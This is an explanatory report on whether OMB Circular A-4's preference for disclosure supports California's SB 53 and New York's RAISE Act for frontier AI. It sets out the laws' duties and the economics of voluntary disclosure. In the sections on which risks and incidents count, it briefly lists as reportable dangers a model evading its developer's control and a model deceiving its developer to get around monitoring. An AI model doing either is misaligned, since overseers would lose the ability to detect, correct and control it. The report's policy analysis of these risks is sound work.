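# Disclosure Mandates for Frontier AI under OMB Circular A-4

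## What is Circular A-4, and when does it prefer disclosure?

Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to US federal agencies on how to compare the benefits and costs of the rules they propose. The current version dates from September 2003. In one short passage, OMB tells agencies that, for a certain kind of problem, remedies that supply information and leave people free to act on it as they choose "will often be preferred". These remedies include labels, ratings and mandatory disclosure.

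Legislators in California and New York have made disclosure their main tool against the gravest risks of frontier AI, the most capable models, which take enormous computing power to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophe would harm many people who have never bought anything from an AI developer. Whether OMB's preference for disclosure extends to risks to these people depends on the circular's wording and the reasoning behind it.

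### The order behind the circular

The circular is based on Executive Order 12866, "Regulatory Planning and Review", which President Bill Clinton signed in September 1993 and his successors have kept, with amendments. Under the order, agencies should issue only those rules that the law requires, that help to interpret the law, or that answer a compelling need, mainly the failure of private markets to protect health, safety or the environment.

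An agency that drafts a significant rule sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB. OIRA's staff read the draft, pass it to other interested agencies, and can return it for more work. For "economically significant" rules, broadly those with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more in a year, the agency must also supply a regulatory impact analysis, a full study of the rule's likely consequences. Circular A-4 is the manual for writing that analysis. The same duty applies when an agency wants to repeal or loosen a rule.

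OMB expects the study to explain why the action is needed, examine alternatives, and evaluate the benefits and costs of the proposed action and the main alternatives. The statement of need comes first because an agency that misdiagnoses the problem will consider the wrong remedies. Analysts must also explain how the conduct a rule requires leads to the expected benefits. In OMB's example of safety equipment, they must show how the equipment reduces risk. That is mostly an engineering question, but the link is harder to show for disclosure, because a published document doesn't reduce risk until somebody reads it and acts differently.

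Circular A-4 measures a rule's benefits and costs against a baseline, the best assessment of how the world would look without the rule. Present conditions are often a fair guide to the baseline, but OMB tells analysts to account for changes in the market, other governments' rules, and how far firms comply with existing rules. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice affects the result, analysts should consider measuring against each. If an agency proposed a federal requirement to publish safety documents that some firms already publish voluntarily and others publish under state law, it could count only the benefits and costs of the additional publication caused by its rule.

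Many benefits are hard to measure, and for those OMB recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, which calculates how small the unmeasured benefit could be before the rule's net benefits fall to zero. If a rule costs *C* dollars a year and its measured benefits are *B*, the unmeasured benefit must be worth at least *C* − *B*. For example, a hypothetical labelling rule that costs $10 million a year and has $6 million in measured benefits breaks even if its other effects are worth $4 million. For a rule meant to prevent a rare disaster, the analyst can express the threshold as a probability. If one disaster would cost *L* dollars, the rule must lower its yearly chance by at least (*C* − *B*)/*L*. The analysis shows the official who signs the rule how large the benefit would have to be, but it doesn't show that the benefit is that large.

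The main measure is the total for society, but McKenney points out in *Updating Circular A-4* that it also matters who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. OMB has agencies describe these distributional effects separately. It also has them focus on people in the United States and report effects abroad apart from the main figures, so the estimate for any disaster that crossed borders would be split.

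### Two market failures

OMB names three major types of market failure: externality, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. Market power, the ability of firms to hold back output and raise prices, matters little here. The other two matter a great deal, and the case for disclosure differs considerably depending on which of them an agency has found.

An externality arises when "one party's actions impose uncompensated benefits or costs on another party". OMB's example is a factory whose smoke harms the health of local residents and soils their property. Because the owner doesn't pay for this damage, he has too little reason to cut the smoke. OMB also uses economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were costless and property rights were clear, the factory and its neighbours would reach an agreement without government help. On this view, externalities persist because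 bargaining is costly or property rights are unclear. Both obstacles look severe for an AI catastrophe, whose victims could be anyone and could hardly negotiate beforehand.

Information asymmetry occurs when one side of a transaction knows something important that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing, and the buyer, who doesn't, pays too much. OMB requires an agency to show more than the possible existence of such a gap before citing it as a reason to regulate. Information costs money to produce and spread, like any other good, so a market may still supply enough of it without supplying all of it. Sellers advertise their strengths, some offer warranties, and third parties test products and publish the results.

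OMB treats poor processing of information as a separate problem from a lack of information. It says people often make such mistakes about events with low probability and high consequences, which fairly describes the disasters that AI laws target. People who can easily picture an incident tend to overestimate its likelihood, while others are too optimistic. But OMB warns that "the mere possibility of poor information processing is not enough to justify regulation", and an agency that cites such errors to justify a rule must document them.

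A car buyer can avoid losing money if she is told about a defect, but a factory's neighbour may know all about the smoke and still have to breathe it. Missing information and harm to third parties can occur in the same market, and they probably do in frontier AI, where a developer may know of a dangerous capability in its model that neither its customers nor the public have heard of. Telling the customers would close the information gap between buyer and seller, but that alone would give the customers no reason to pay for a stranger's safety and would give the stranger no say in the sale.

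### The passage on informational measures

Circular A-4's advice on disclosure appears in its section on alternative regulatory approaches, which an agency reaches after deciding that federal action is appropriate. The heading, "Informational Measures Rather than Regulation", is a little misleading because a mandatory disclosure rule is itself a regulation. Informational measures differ from other rules in that they supply facts and do not prescribe conduct.

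Under the passage's opening sentence, informational remedies "will often be preferred" when an agency is contemplating action against "a market failure that arises from inadequate or asymmetric information". The preference therefore depends on a finding that the lack of information causes the market failure, not merely that information is scarce or that more of it would be useful. Even then, "often" leaves room for exceptions. The passage does not mention externalities, and OMB cites no study there to support the preference.

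Informational measures can take several forms. The government can set up a standardised testing and rating system and make its use mandatory or voluntary for firms. It can require disclosure in advertising, on labels or in leaflets enclosed with the product. It can also provide the information itself through publications, telephone hotlines or public interest broadcasts. Nearly all of these are designed to inform consumers.

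The AI laws only partly fit OMB's category of informational remedies. The safety documents that developers publish under SB 53 are mandatory disclosure in the ordinary sense, though they will rarely be enclosed with a product. The incident reports that developers file with a state office match none of the forms on OMB's list. The circular does mention "periodic reporting", but as a method of enforcement, alongside on-site inspections and penalties. Such reports help officials check whether firms obey some other requirement. An agency could defend a filing duty on those grounds, but it could not rely on the preference for informational remedies.

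OMB's stated reason for preferring disclosure is that better information, particularly about "the concealed characteristics of products", gives consumers more choice than a mandatory standard or a ban would. Choice matters because buyers differ. A cyclist who rides only in the park may sensibly want a cheaper, less protective helmet than one who rides in traffic. A uniform standard would remove the cheaper helmet from the market, while a label lets each cyclist decide. This works well as long as the buyer bears the consequences. When a third party bears them, the choice that disclosure preserves includes the choice to risk someone else's life, so OMB's reason no longer counts in favour of disclosure and may count against it.

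Disclosure has drawbacks, and OMB remarks that some of its effects are "easily overlooked". Firms have to gather the information and communicate it. A mandated message can also displace something more useful, as when a compulsory warning takes up space on a packet that the maker would have used for instructions. Readers may ignore or misunderstand the information. Firms may also overinvest in what they must disclose. For example, if a label has to show one ingredient, manufacturers have a reason to work on that ingredient and neglect others that matter as much. A developer of frontier AI might similarly shift effort from risks it need not write about to those it must.

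When the evidence does not clearly favour one informational measure over another, OMB advises analysts to consider "the least intrusive informational alternative sufficient to accomplish the regulatory objective". It suggests that a voluntary rating system may be enough, since firms that score well will want to advertise their scores. Buyers can then draw their own conclusions about firms that do not. This depends on buyers caring about the quality that the ratings measure, because otherwise firms gain little from a good score.

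Disclosure also appears in the circular's list of rules that face a "particularly demanding burden of proof". The list includes price controls and production quotas in competitive markets, and mandatory uniform quality standards where the problem "can be adequately dealt with" by voluntary standards or by disclosure of the hazard "to buyers or users". As before, a warning has to be adequate to the problem and reach the people who buy or use the product. The list also includes controls on who may enter a business, except where they are indispensable to protect health and safety, such as the tests that commercial pilots must pass. An agency would therefore have to work hard to justify a licence for AI developers, but the circular would not rule one out.

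### What OMB suggests for externalities

Circular A-4 prescribes no single remedy for externalities and does not sort its list of regulatory tools by type of market failure. Several of the tools suit harm to outsiders much better than disclosure does, because they change what the harmful activity costs the firm. The circular calls these market-oriented approaches, and OMB wants agencies to explore them before direct controls. They include fees, penalties, subsidies, tradable permits, changes in liability (including changes that alter insurers' incentives), and requirements to post a bond or carry insurance. In OMB's example, firms that cut air pollution by more than the law requires can bank or sell the difference. A fee on smoke would give the factory's owner a reason to cut it even if no customer has ever heard of the neighbours.

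When a rule must govern conduct directly, OMB recommends performance standards, which set a required result and let the firm choose the method, over design standards, which prescribe the method. It also tells agencies to consider antitrust enforcement, consumer product liability suits, and administrative compensation schemes as alternatives to regulation.

An agency can still propose disclosure to address an externality. OMB tells agencies to examine every serious alternative, and disclosure may be cheap or may be the only thing officials know enough to require. But it doesn't get the preference it has when the problem is asymmetric information. The agency would have to show how publishing the facts would reduce injuries to people who are not party to the sale, and then ask whether a fee, a liability rule or a performance standard would do more at the same cost.

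### The 2023 revision and the return to the 2003 text

OMB did not revise the 2003 circular for two decades. It published a draft revision in April 2023, under President Biden's order on "Modernizing Regulatory Review", and a final version of more than 90 pages that November. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the draft with the old text section by section. They found the advice on regulatory alternatives broadly similar, with one notable addition to the passage on informational measures, "nudges", which are changes to default settings or to how people receive information. OMB also dropped the sentence about the mere possibility of poor information processing and treated behavioural biases as a possible ground for regulation in their own right. A new section cautioned that more information may not solve an information problem, because it can overload or confuse recipients.

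GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) shows that the final version kept the nudges. A peer reviewer, in *Advice on Guidance*, wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever claims that a specific bias exists and that a specific nudge will correct it, and pointed to recent meta-analyses that show how hard it is to make nudges work. Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, called for an end to nudges and a return of the "presumption against economic regulation", the heading under which the 2003 text lists its disfavoured rules.

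In *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023), law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Shelley Welton criticized the draft from the other side, objecting that OMB was ranking regulatory tools in the abstract. The draft described performance standards as "often superior" to design standards, although scholars had found little evidence that they work better in general. It also stated, without citation, that positive net benefits are particularly difficult to show for entry controls, uniform quality standards and similar rules. Sitaraman and Welton asked OMB to have agencies weigh every design in its context, "without putting a thumb on the scale". They mentioned disclosure only in passing, as one of the substitutes whose inadequacy an agency must show before it turns to stronger tools. Still, their complaint applies to the passage on informational measures, which also states a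 preference without evidence.

OMB responded that it had addressed the concern about performance standards, in the explanation accompanying the final text. The final version told agencies not to generalise about which type of standard makes compliance cheaper to secure. A footnote on baselines in the 2023 version would also have mattered a good deal for disclosure. It advised agencies that when a rule leads to later policy changes, they should generally attribute the effects of those changes to the later policies, not to the rule. A disclosure rule whose main benefit was to prompt better regulation later would therefore have received little credit for it.

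The revised text applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 circular (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025). That return removed the material on nudges and the softer language on design. OMB again advises that performance standards are "generally superior", a stronger claim than the one Sitaraman and Welton had found astonishing.

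The 2003 text appears not to have changed since then. In February 2026, Cordes (2026) published *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, which argues for a revision, as he first did when he was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft. OMB replaced the circular twice between November 2023 and February 2025, so anyone preparing an analysis would do well to check with OMB which version is current.

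### Federal agencies only

OMB addressed Circular A-4 to the heads of federal executive agencies, and it applies only to those agencies. Congress and state legislatures can pass laws without a regulatory impact analysis under the circular, so California's and New York's legislatures were free to choose disclosure for any reason. An agency that carries out a federal statute must describe its authority and how much discretion the statute leaves it, and the analysis matters most within that discretion.

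SB 53 and the RAISE Act are therefore test cases for a federal disclosure mandate. No federal agency has to defend them under Circular A-4, but they are real examples of disclosure mandates for frontier AI, and a federal analyst could use their results as evidence. OMB describes the states as a "testing ground for experimentation with alternative regulatory policies". It also thinks that problems that cross state lines, such as acid rain, probably belong with the federal government, and that the local benefits of state rules may not justify "the national costs of a fragmented regulatory system". A catastrophe caused by an AI model could also cross state lines. If a federal agency proposed its own rule, the two state laws would form part of its baseline, and OMB's guidance would have the agency consider whether to cut them back or build on them.

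## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Under both state laws, a developer must post some documents on its website and send others to a state office that keeps them confidential. In California, it must also give a few notices to some of its own staff. Some of the most informative documents go only to the state, so customers, investors and job-seekers cannot react to them.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act repeats much of SB 53 word for word, so most of the duties are the same in both states.

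### Why lawmakers chose transparency

California's earlier bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much more demanding. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

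Newsom turned to a working group of academics and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group's June 2025 report favoured public disclosure of safety practices and testing, checks by outside experts, incident reporting to the government, and protection for whistleblowers. The group drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had concealed their research on smoking. In a July 9, 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was widening SB 53 along these lines and credited the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

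Legislators removed much of the verification from California's SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether the developer had followed its safety protocol and to send a summary to the attorney general. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened the law.

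New York took a similar path. The original RAISE Act required a yearly outside audit and barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has neither provision, according to law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul said the law created a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind, according to Government Technology.

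The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with the legislators' reasons for requiring disclosure. They found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. They wrote that transparency could advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that prompt incident reports would let the government monitor dangers and respond to them. New York's legislators repeated most of these reasons in the amending bill, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in January.

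Both sets of findings mention consumers only in passing. The legislators expected the government and the public to use the information, and they did not find that buyers' ignorance caused the danger. An agency would need that finding before it could rely on Circular A-4's preference for disclosure. California's legislators also wrote that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the act does not make due care a legal duty.

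### Which developers, and which risks

Both laws apply to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an existing model further. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under New York's act.

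Because the test is revenue, a developer that has raised billions from investors but sold little escapes the heaviest duties. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would close that gap by covering any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. California's legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, though they acknowledged that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

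New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and the work of Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 has no such exemptions and no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in both laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

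- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws cover harm to third parties as well as customers, but the definition is otherwise narrow. It seems to exclude cyberattacks that a criminal personally directs using a model only as an assistant, because the listed cyberattacks are those a model carries out without real supervision. It also seems to exclude harm that builds up over many small incidents. The laws leave out risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

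Developers must report a narrower set of events, called critical safety incidents. The first kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The second and third are loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds), that results in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

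Deception is the only listed incident that developers must report before anyone is harmed. The plain wording of both laws would not require a report if thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet harmed anyone. Early notice of such a theft might be among the most useful reports a state could receive, since the thieves could remove the model's safeguards.

### Who receives each document

The two main public documents are the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and the transparency report, which accompanies a new or substantially modified model. The table sorts these and the other items by recipient.

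| Recipient | Document | Who provides it | Timing in California | Timing in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Yearly review; notice of material changes within 30 days | Same |
| The public | Transparency report: basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | Same |
| The public | Transparency report: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large developers | By the time of release | Same |
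| The public | List of developers that have filed disclosure statements | State office | No such list | No set date |
| State office, in confidence | Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| State office, in confidence | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
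| State office | Disclosure statement on ownership, offices and contacts | Large developers | No such duty | Before operating, then at least every two years |
| Police or another suitable authority | Notice of an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Governor and legislature | Anonymised summary of incidents | State office | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |
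| Governor and legislature | Anonymised summary of employees' reports | Attorney general | Yearly from January 2027 | No such duty |
| Employees | Notice of whistleblower rights | All frontier developers | Permanent posting or yearly written notice | No such duty |
| Employees | Progress updates to anyone who reports a danger internally | Large developers | Monthly | No such duty |

The public documents describe what a developer plans to do and what it found before release. The confidential ones record what has gone wrong and the risks from models the developer uses internally. A business customer choosing between two developers can compare their frameworks but not their incident records, unless the developers volunteer them.

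### What the public can read

A large developer must write, publish and comply with its framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from a model that gets around oversight inside the company. California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

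Each developer chooses what its framework commits it to. A developer that promises to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons before release breaks the law if it skips the test, while a rival that never made the promise can skip it lawfully. A developer can also change its framework, even to lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Since the state can fine a developer for breaking its promises but not for making modest ones, developers have some reason to keep their promises modest.

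Even so, both laws go beyond disclosure by requiring developers to comply with their published frameworks, and officials could use the confidential filings to check whether they do.

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report need only state the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and the developer's website and contact method. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A large developer that used no outside evaluators complies by reporting that fact.

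Developers can publish the transparency report at the moment of release, so outsiders may have no time to read it and object before a model is in use. The duty to publish applies when a developer makes a model available to third parties, other than those mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore use a powerful new model internally for months before it had to publish a report. During that time, the main formal source of information about the model's risks would be the company's confidential summaries to the state.

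### What only the state sees

In California these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. In New York they go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services. A large developer in California can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the office in writing, but in New York the office must agree to the change. The New York department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

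California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Putting off a formal conclusion therefore does not extend the New York deadline. In both states, the report gives the date, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, but officials are only required to review those from developers.

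California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state's own office might never receive the reports if California approved a federal substitute.

Both laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California's legislators reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason for some secrecy, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But the exemptions cover every such report in full, even if it contains nothing dangerous.

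Officials can share some of this material with other parts of government. California's attorney general or emergency office can send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The office may weigh trade secrets but doesn't have to.

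The public will learn of incidents mainly through the yearly summaries, which officials must anonymise and aggregate. Few companies train models of this size, so a detailed summary could easily reveal which one had the incident, and officials may therefore publish very little. New York's summary can also include the office's observations on the safety of frontier models and recommended changes to the act.

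New York requires a disclosure statement that has no equivalent in California. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement lists the developer's trading names, its New York offices, its contact people, and anyone who owns at least 5 percent of the developer if it is privately held, or at least 50 percent if it is publicly listed. Large developers must also pay a share of the state office's running costs. A missing or false statement can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day.

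This resembles a licence, except that the act lists no grounds on which the office could refuse a complete statement. The act exempts incident reports from public-records law but does not extend that exemption to these statements, so outsiders may be able to obtain some of the ownership details. Those details could help an official find the people responsible for a model, but they don't show what the model can do.

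### What employees can report

Employees often know of problems that a company's documents leave out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The provision does not protect a report to a journalist.

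SB 53 defines a covered employee as one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a hidden danger while working on something else may not qualify. Wiener's bill originally protected employees in general, but the later text in CalMatters' digests changes "an employee" to "a covered employee". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

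Those who qualify get fairly strong protection. If a safety tester is dismissed after reporting a danger and shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees if she wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

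Unlike the rest of SB 53, this part covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computing threshold.

New York's original act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the amended version dropped that section. Staff in New York must rely on general employment law and have no right to an anonymous reporting channel. For a company with offices in both states, the protection may depend on where a concern arises.

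### False statements, redactions and penalties

Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. They also bar large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could cover an executive's remarks in an interview. It does not apply to a statement that was both reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. An honest forecast that turned out wrong would probably be safe, but good faith would not protect a claim that no reasonable developer would have made.

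Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires them to send the full text to the state, and readers largely have to trust the reasons developers give for redactions.

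In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. New York's act explicitly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, and much less for the biggest companies.

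The main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

New York can expand its disclosure requirements without new legislation. The section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as post-incident information and the direct filing of frameworks with the office. The office might require developers to publish an account of an incident once the danger has passed, which would give customers and investors information they would otherwise not see. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

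### What neither law demands

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A large developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards, but no official decides whether they are adequate. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to amend the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). It would direct DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

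Developers also do not need approval before releasing a model, and they face no waiting period. Neither law gives officials a specific power to stop a release or shut a model down. Neither law requires outside audits, although Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California's newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

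Some of the officials who chose disclosure now want requirements that go beyond it. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations for state-set baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. RAISE Act 2.0 would add yearly outside safety audits in New York. As they stand, SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer release a model it judges dangerous if its framework allows the release and it summarises the assessment honestly.

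## Can customers' choices reduce a risk that falls on other people?

The public documents that both states require need readers who will act on them, and customers seem the obvious candidates. A buyer who learns that a model is risky can pay less for it or switch to a rival, and a developer that loses enough business has a reason to fix the problem. Investors and employees can apply similar pressure by selling their shares or taking other jobs. Economists have a well-developed theory of this market channel and a fair amount of evidence for it, but most of that evidence comes from products whose dangers fall on their buyers.

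### Why a seller would reveal its own faults

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) showed that a seller may disclose bad news even when no law requires it. His model has a single seller who knows what he is selling and customers who can check any claim after the sale. The seller may be vague but may not lie. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and its label promises "at least six". A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer assumes it is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he prints the true number, even when it is low.

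*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data about a product to show. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he holds back must be very bad, so his best reply is to show everything. The result holds only if showing the data costs nothing and buyers can tell when he is holding something back.

With several sellers, the best firm discloses first to stand out from the rest. Customers then think less of the firms that haven't disclosed, so the second-best firm discloses too, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this "unraveling". If it worked perfectly, a disclosure law would give customers no information that sellers had not already disclosed.

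Voluntary disclosure often fails. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the basic result that sellers will disclose quality voluntarily, and review what happens without them. If disclosure costs money, only sellers above some level of quality will disclose. Two rivals may both withhold information because a side-by-side comparison would start a price war. The maker of a slightly less harmful cigarette may not want to advertise the difference, since doing so would remind smokers that every cigarette harms them. Customers may also ignore the information.

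In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post than the worse ones, apparently because not posting could itself suggest confidence. A mandate can help buyers in markets like this, and OMB prefers disclosure for this kind of problem.

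Unraveling also assumes that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. Grossman defines quality as the characteristics that give the buyer utility, and ranks products by what an informed buyer would pay. If two versions would fetch the same price, he remarks, it does not matter to the buyer which one he gets. Grossman was not writing about harm to outsiders, but his reasoning extends to it. If two AI models serve a customer equally well, but one is more likely to help a stranger release a pathogen, a customer who cares only about himself would pay the same for either. The developer of the safer model therefore gains nothing by announcing the difference. A customer who hears nothing has no reason to assume the worst, because the riskier model would serve him just as well. A law requiring both developers to publish the facts would inform him without changing what he will pay.

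The major developers published safety frameworks before any state law required them to. This looks a little like unraveling, but customers were not the only possible audience. Milgrom applies his model to a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator as well as to a salesman trying to persuade a customer. A developer that hopes to head off stricter laws has a reason to publish its framework even if no customer reads it.

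### An invented safeguard

This example uses invented figures to show how much the interests of customers and society can differ. Suppose a developer could install a safeguard for $40 million a year that would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The expected saving is 0.1 percent of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, so society would gain a net $60 million a year.

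Now suppose that customers would bear 2 percent of the harm and strangers the other 98 percent. The customers know all about the safeguard, believe that it works, and care only about their own losses. The safeguard saves them an expected $2 million a year, so they will pay at most that much for it. Leaving aside what the accident would cost the developer, the developer would be spending $40 million to earn $2 million. It therefore does not adopt the safeguard, and the accident remains as likely as it was when customers knew nothing.

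If customers bear a share *s* of a loss *L*, and a safeguard that costs *C* a year lowers the yearly probability of the loss by *d*, they will cover its cost only if *s* × *d* × *L* is at least *C*. Their share must therefore be at least the safeguard's cost divided by its benefit to society, which is 40 percent in the example. Customers who bear 2 percent of the harm will pay for any safeguard worth at least 50 times its cost. If a $1.5 million test did as much good as the $40 million safeguard, they would pay for it and the developer would run it. Disclosure could therefore get a few safeguards with very high returns adopted and still leave undone many precautions that are well worth their cost.

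Even $2 million is probably too high. How much a customer will pay for a safer model depends on how much harm they avoid by choosing it. A diner who walks out of a dirty restaurant won't get food poisoning there. But if a company switches to a safer developer and the model it gave up helps someone attack its city's power grid, the company loses power along with everyone else. It would suffer that loss whichever developer it paid, so the loss gives it almost no reason to pay more.

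### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that disclosure can reduce risk through customers' choices comes from restaurants, where the diner bears nearly all the risk. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but customers rarely saw the results.

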